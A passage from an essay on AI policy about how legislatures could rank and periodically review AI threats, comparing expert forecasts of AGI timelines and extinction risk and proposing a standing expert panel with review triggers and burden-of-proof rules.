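The five triggers fail in different circumstances, so a legislature can combine them. A yearly review would catch slow changes that never cause a dramatic incident. A capability test or an incident could bring the review forward. Expiry clauses suit burdensome rules better than reporting duties, because if reporting lapsed, officials would have less evidence for deciding whether to renew.

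### How far experts disagree about the future

Some lawmakers may want to move a threat up the list when experts expect it soon, but in 2026 the experts' forecasts differed by about two decades.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg has put a provisional 65% chance on a weaker "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

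An outside panel gave much later dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Panelists estimated when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

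The gap is partly because the panel's milestone is stricter. Company leaders also see unreleased models and benefit when investors expect rapid progress, but neither fact shows which date is more accurate.

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports that 91% of staff who responded to a survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so better information about today's systems may not bring their forecasts closer together.

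Estimates of the risk of disaster differ at least as much. Hanna and Bender had called human extinction from AI a fantasy. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of it happening within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026).

If a law takes six years to prepare and the committee must choose one forecast, the deadline rule is useless. Drafting should have begun in 2023 to be ready for AGI in 2029, but it could wait until 2044 for a milestone in 2050. The committee would do better to record the whole range of forecasts and ask forecasters at both ends what they expect to see by the end of 2027. If their answers differ, what happens by then will give the committee some reason to prefer one side.

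### Who reviews, how often and on what evidence

A standing panel of experts could do most of the reviewing, provided it has the power to see companies' test results and its members disclose their ties to companies. Legislators should make the final decision on priorities, just as the judges in *Pfizer* left politicians to decide what level of risk was acceptable. The panel also needs people who know about discrimination and fraud, because without them it may watch only for new weapons.

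The panel could review the full list every year and meet within 30 days of a trigger. A yearly review alone would be too slow because evidence about AI abilities can become outdated within a year. Bengio and colleagues report that in early 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

Each entry on the list should include which models the evidence covers, what researchers counted and who checked it. The entry on biological weapons would include the fact that the trial used mid-2025 models, and the panel could ask for a new trial. Deadlock should also trigger a review. When the PHP Foundation released the fixes, it also listed changes to its internal structure and argued that its leaders would now hear much sooner about a serious flaw whose repair was stuck on difficult trade-offs. A legislature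 could require the panel to report any threat it has discussed three times without a decision.

The hardest rule to write is the one on who must prove that a threat has moved to another category. If the move only creates a duty to report incidents or share test results, one credible demonstration should be enough. The government should have to produce stronger evidence for a ban or a licensing requirement, as an EU court would require anyway.

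Anyone who wants to move a severe threat down the list should provide evidence about current systems. A year without incidents is not enough, because the rules they want to remove may be the reason there were none. Critics could fairly object that this makes threats easier to add than to remove, and that a list which only grows is useless for setting priorities. One remedy is to require the panel, whenever it moves a threat up, to name another item that should get less of the legislature's time.
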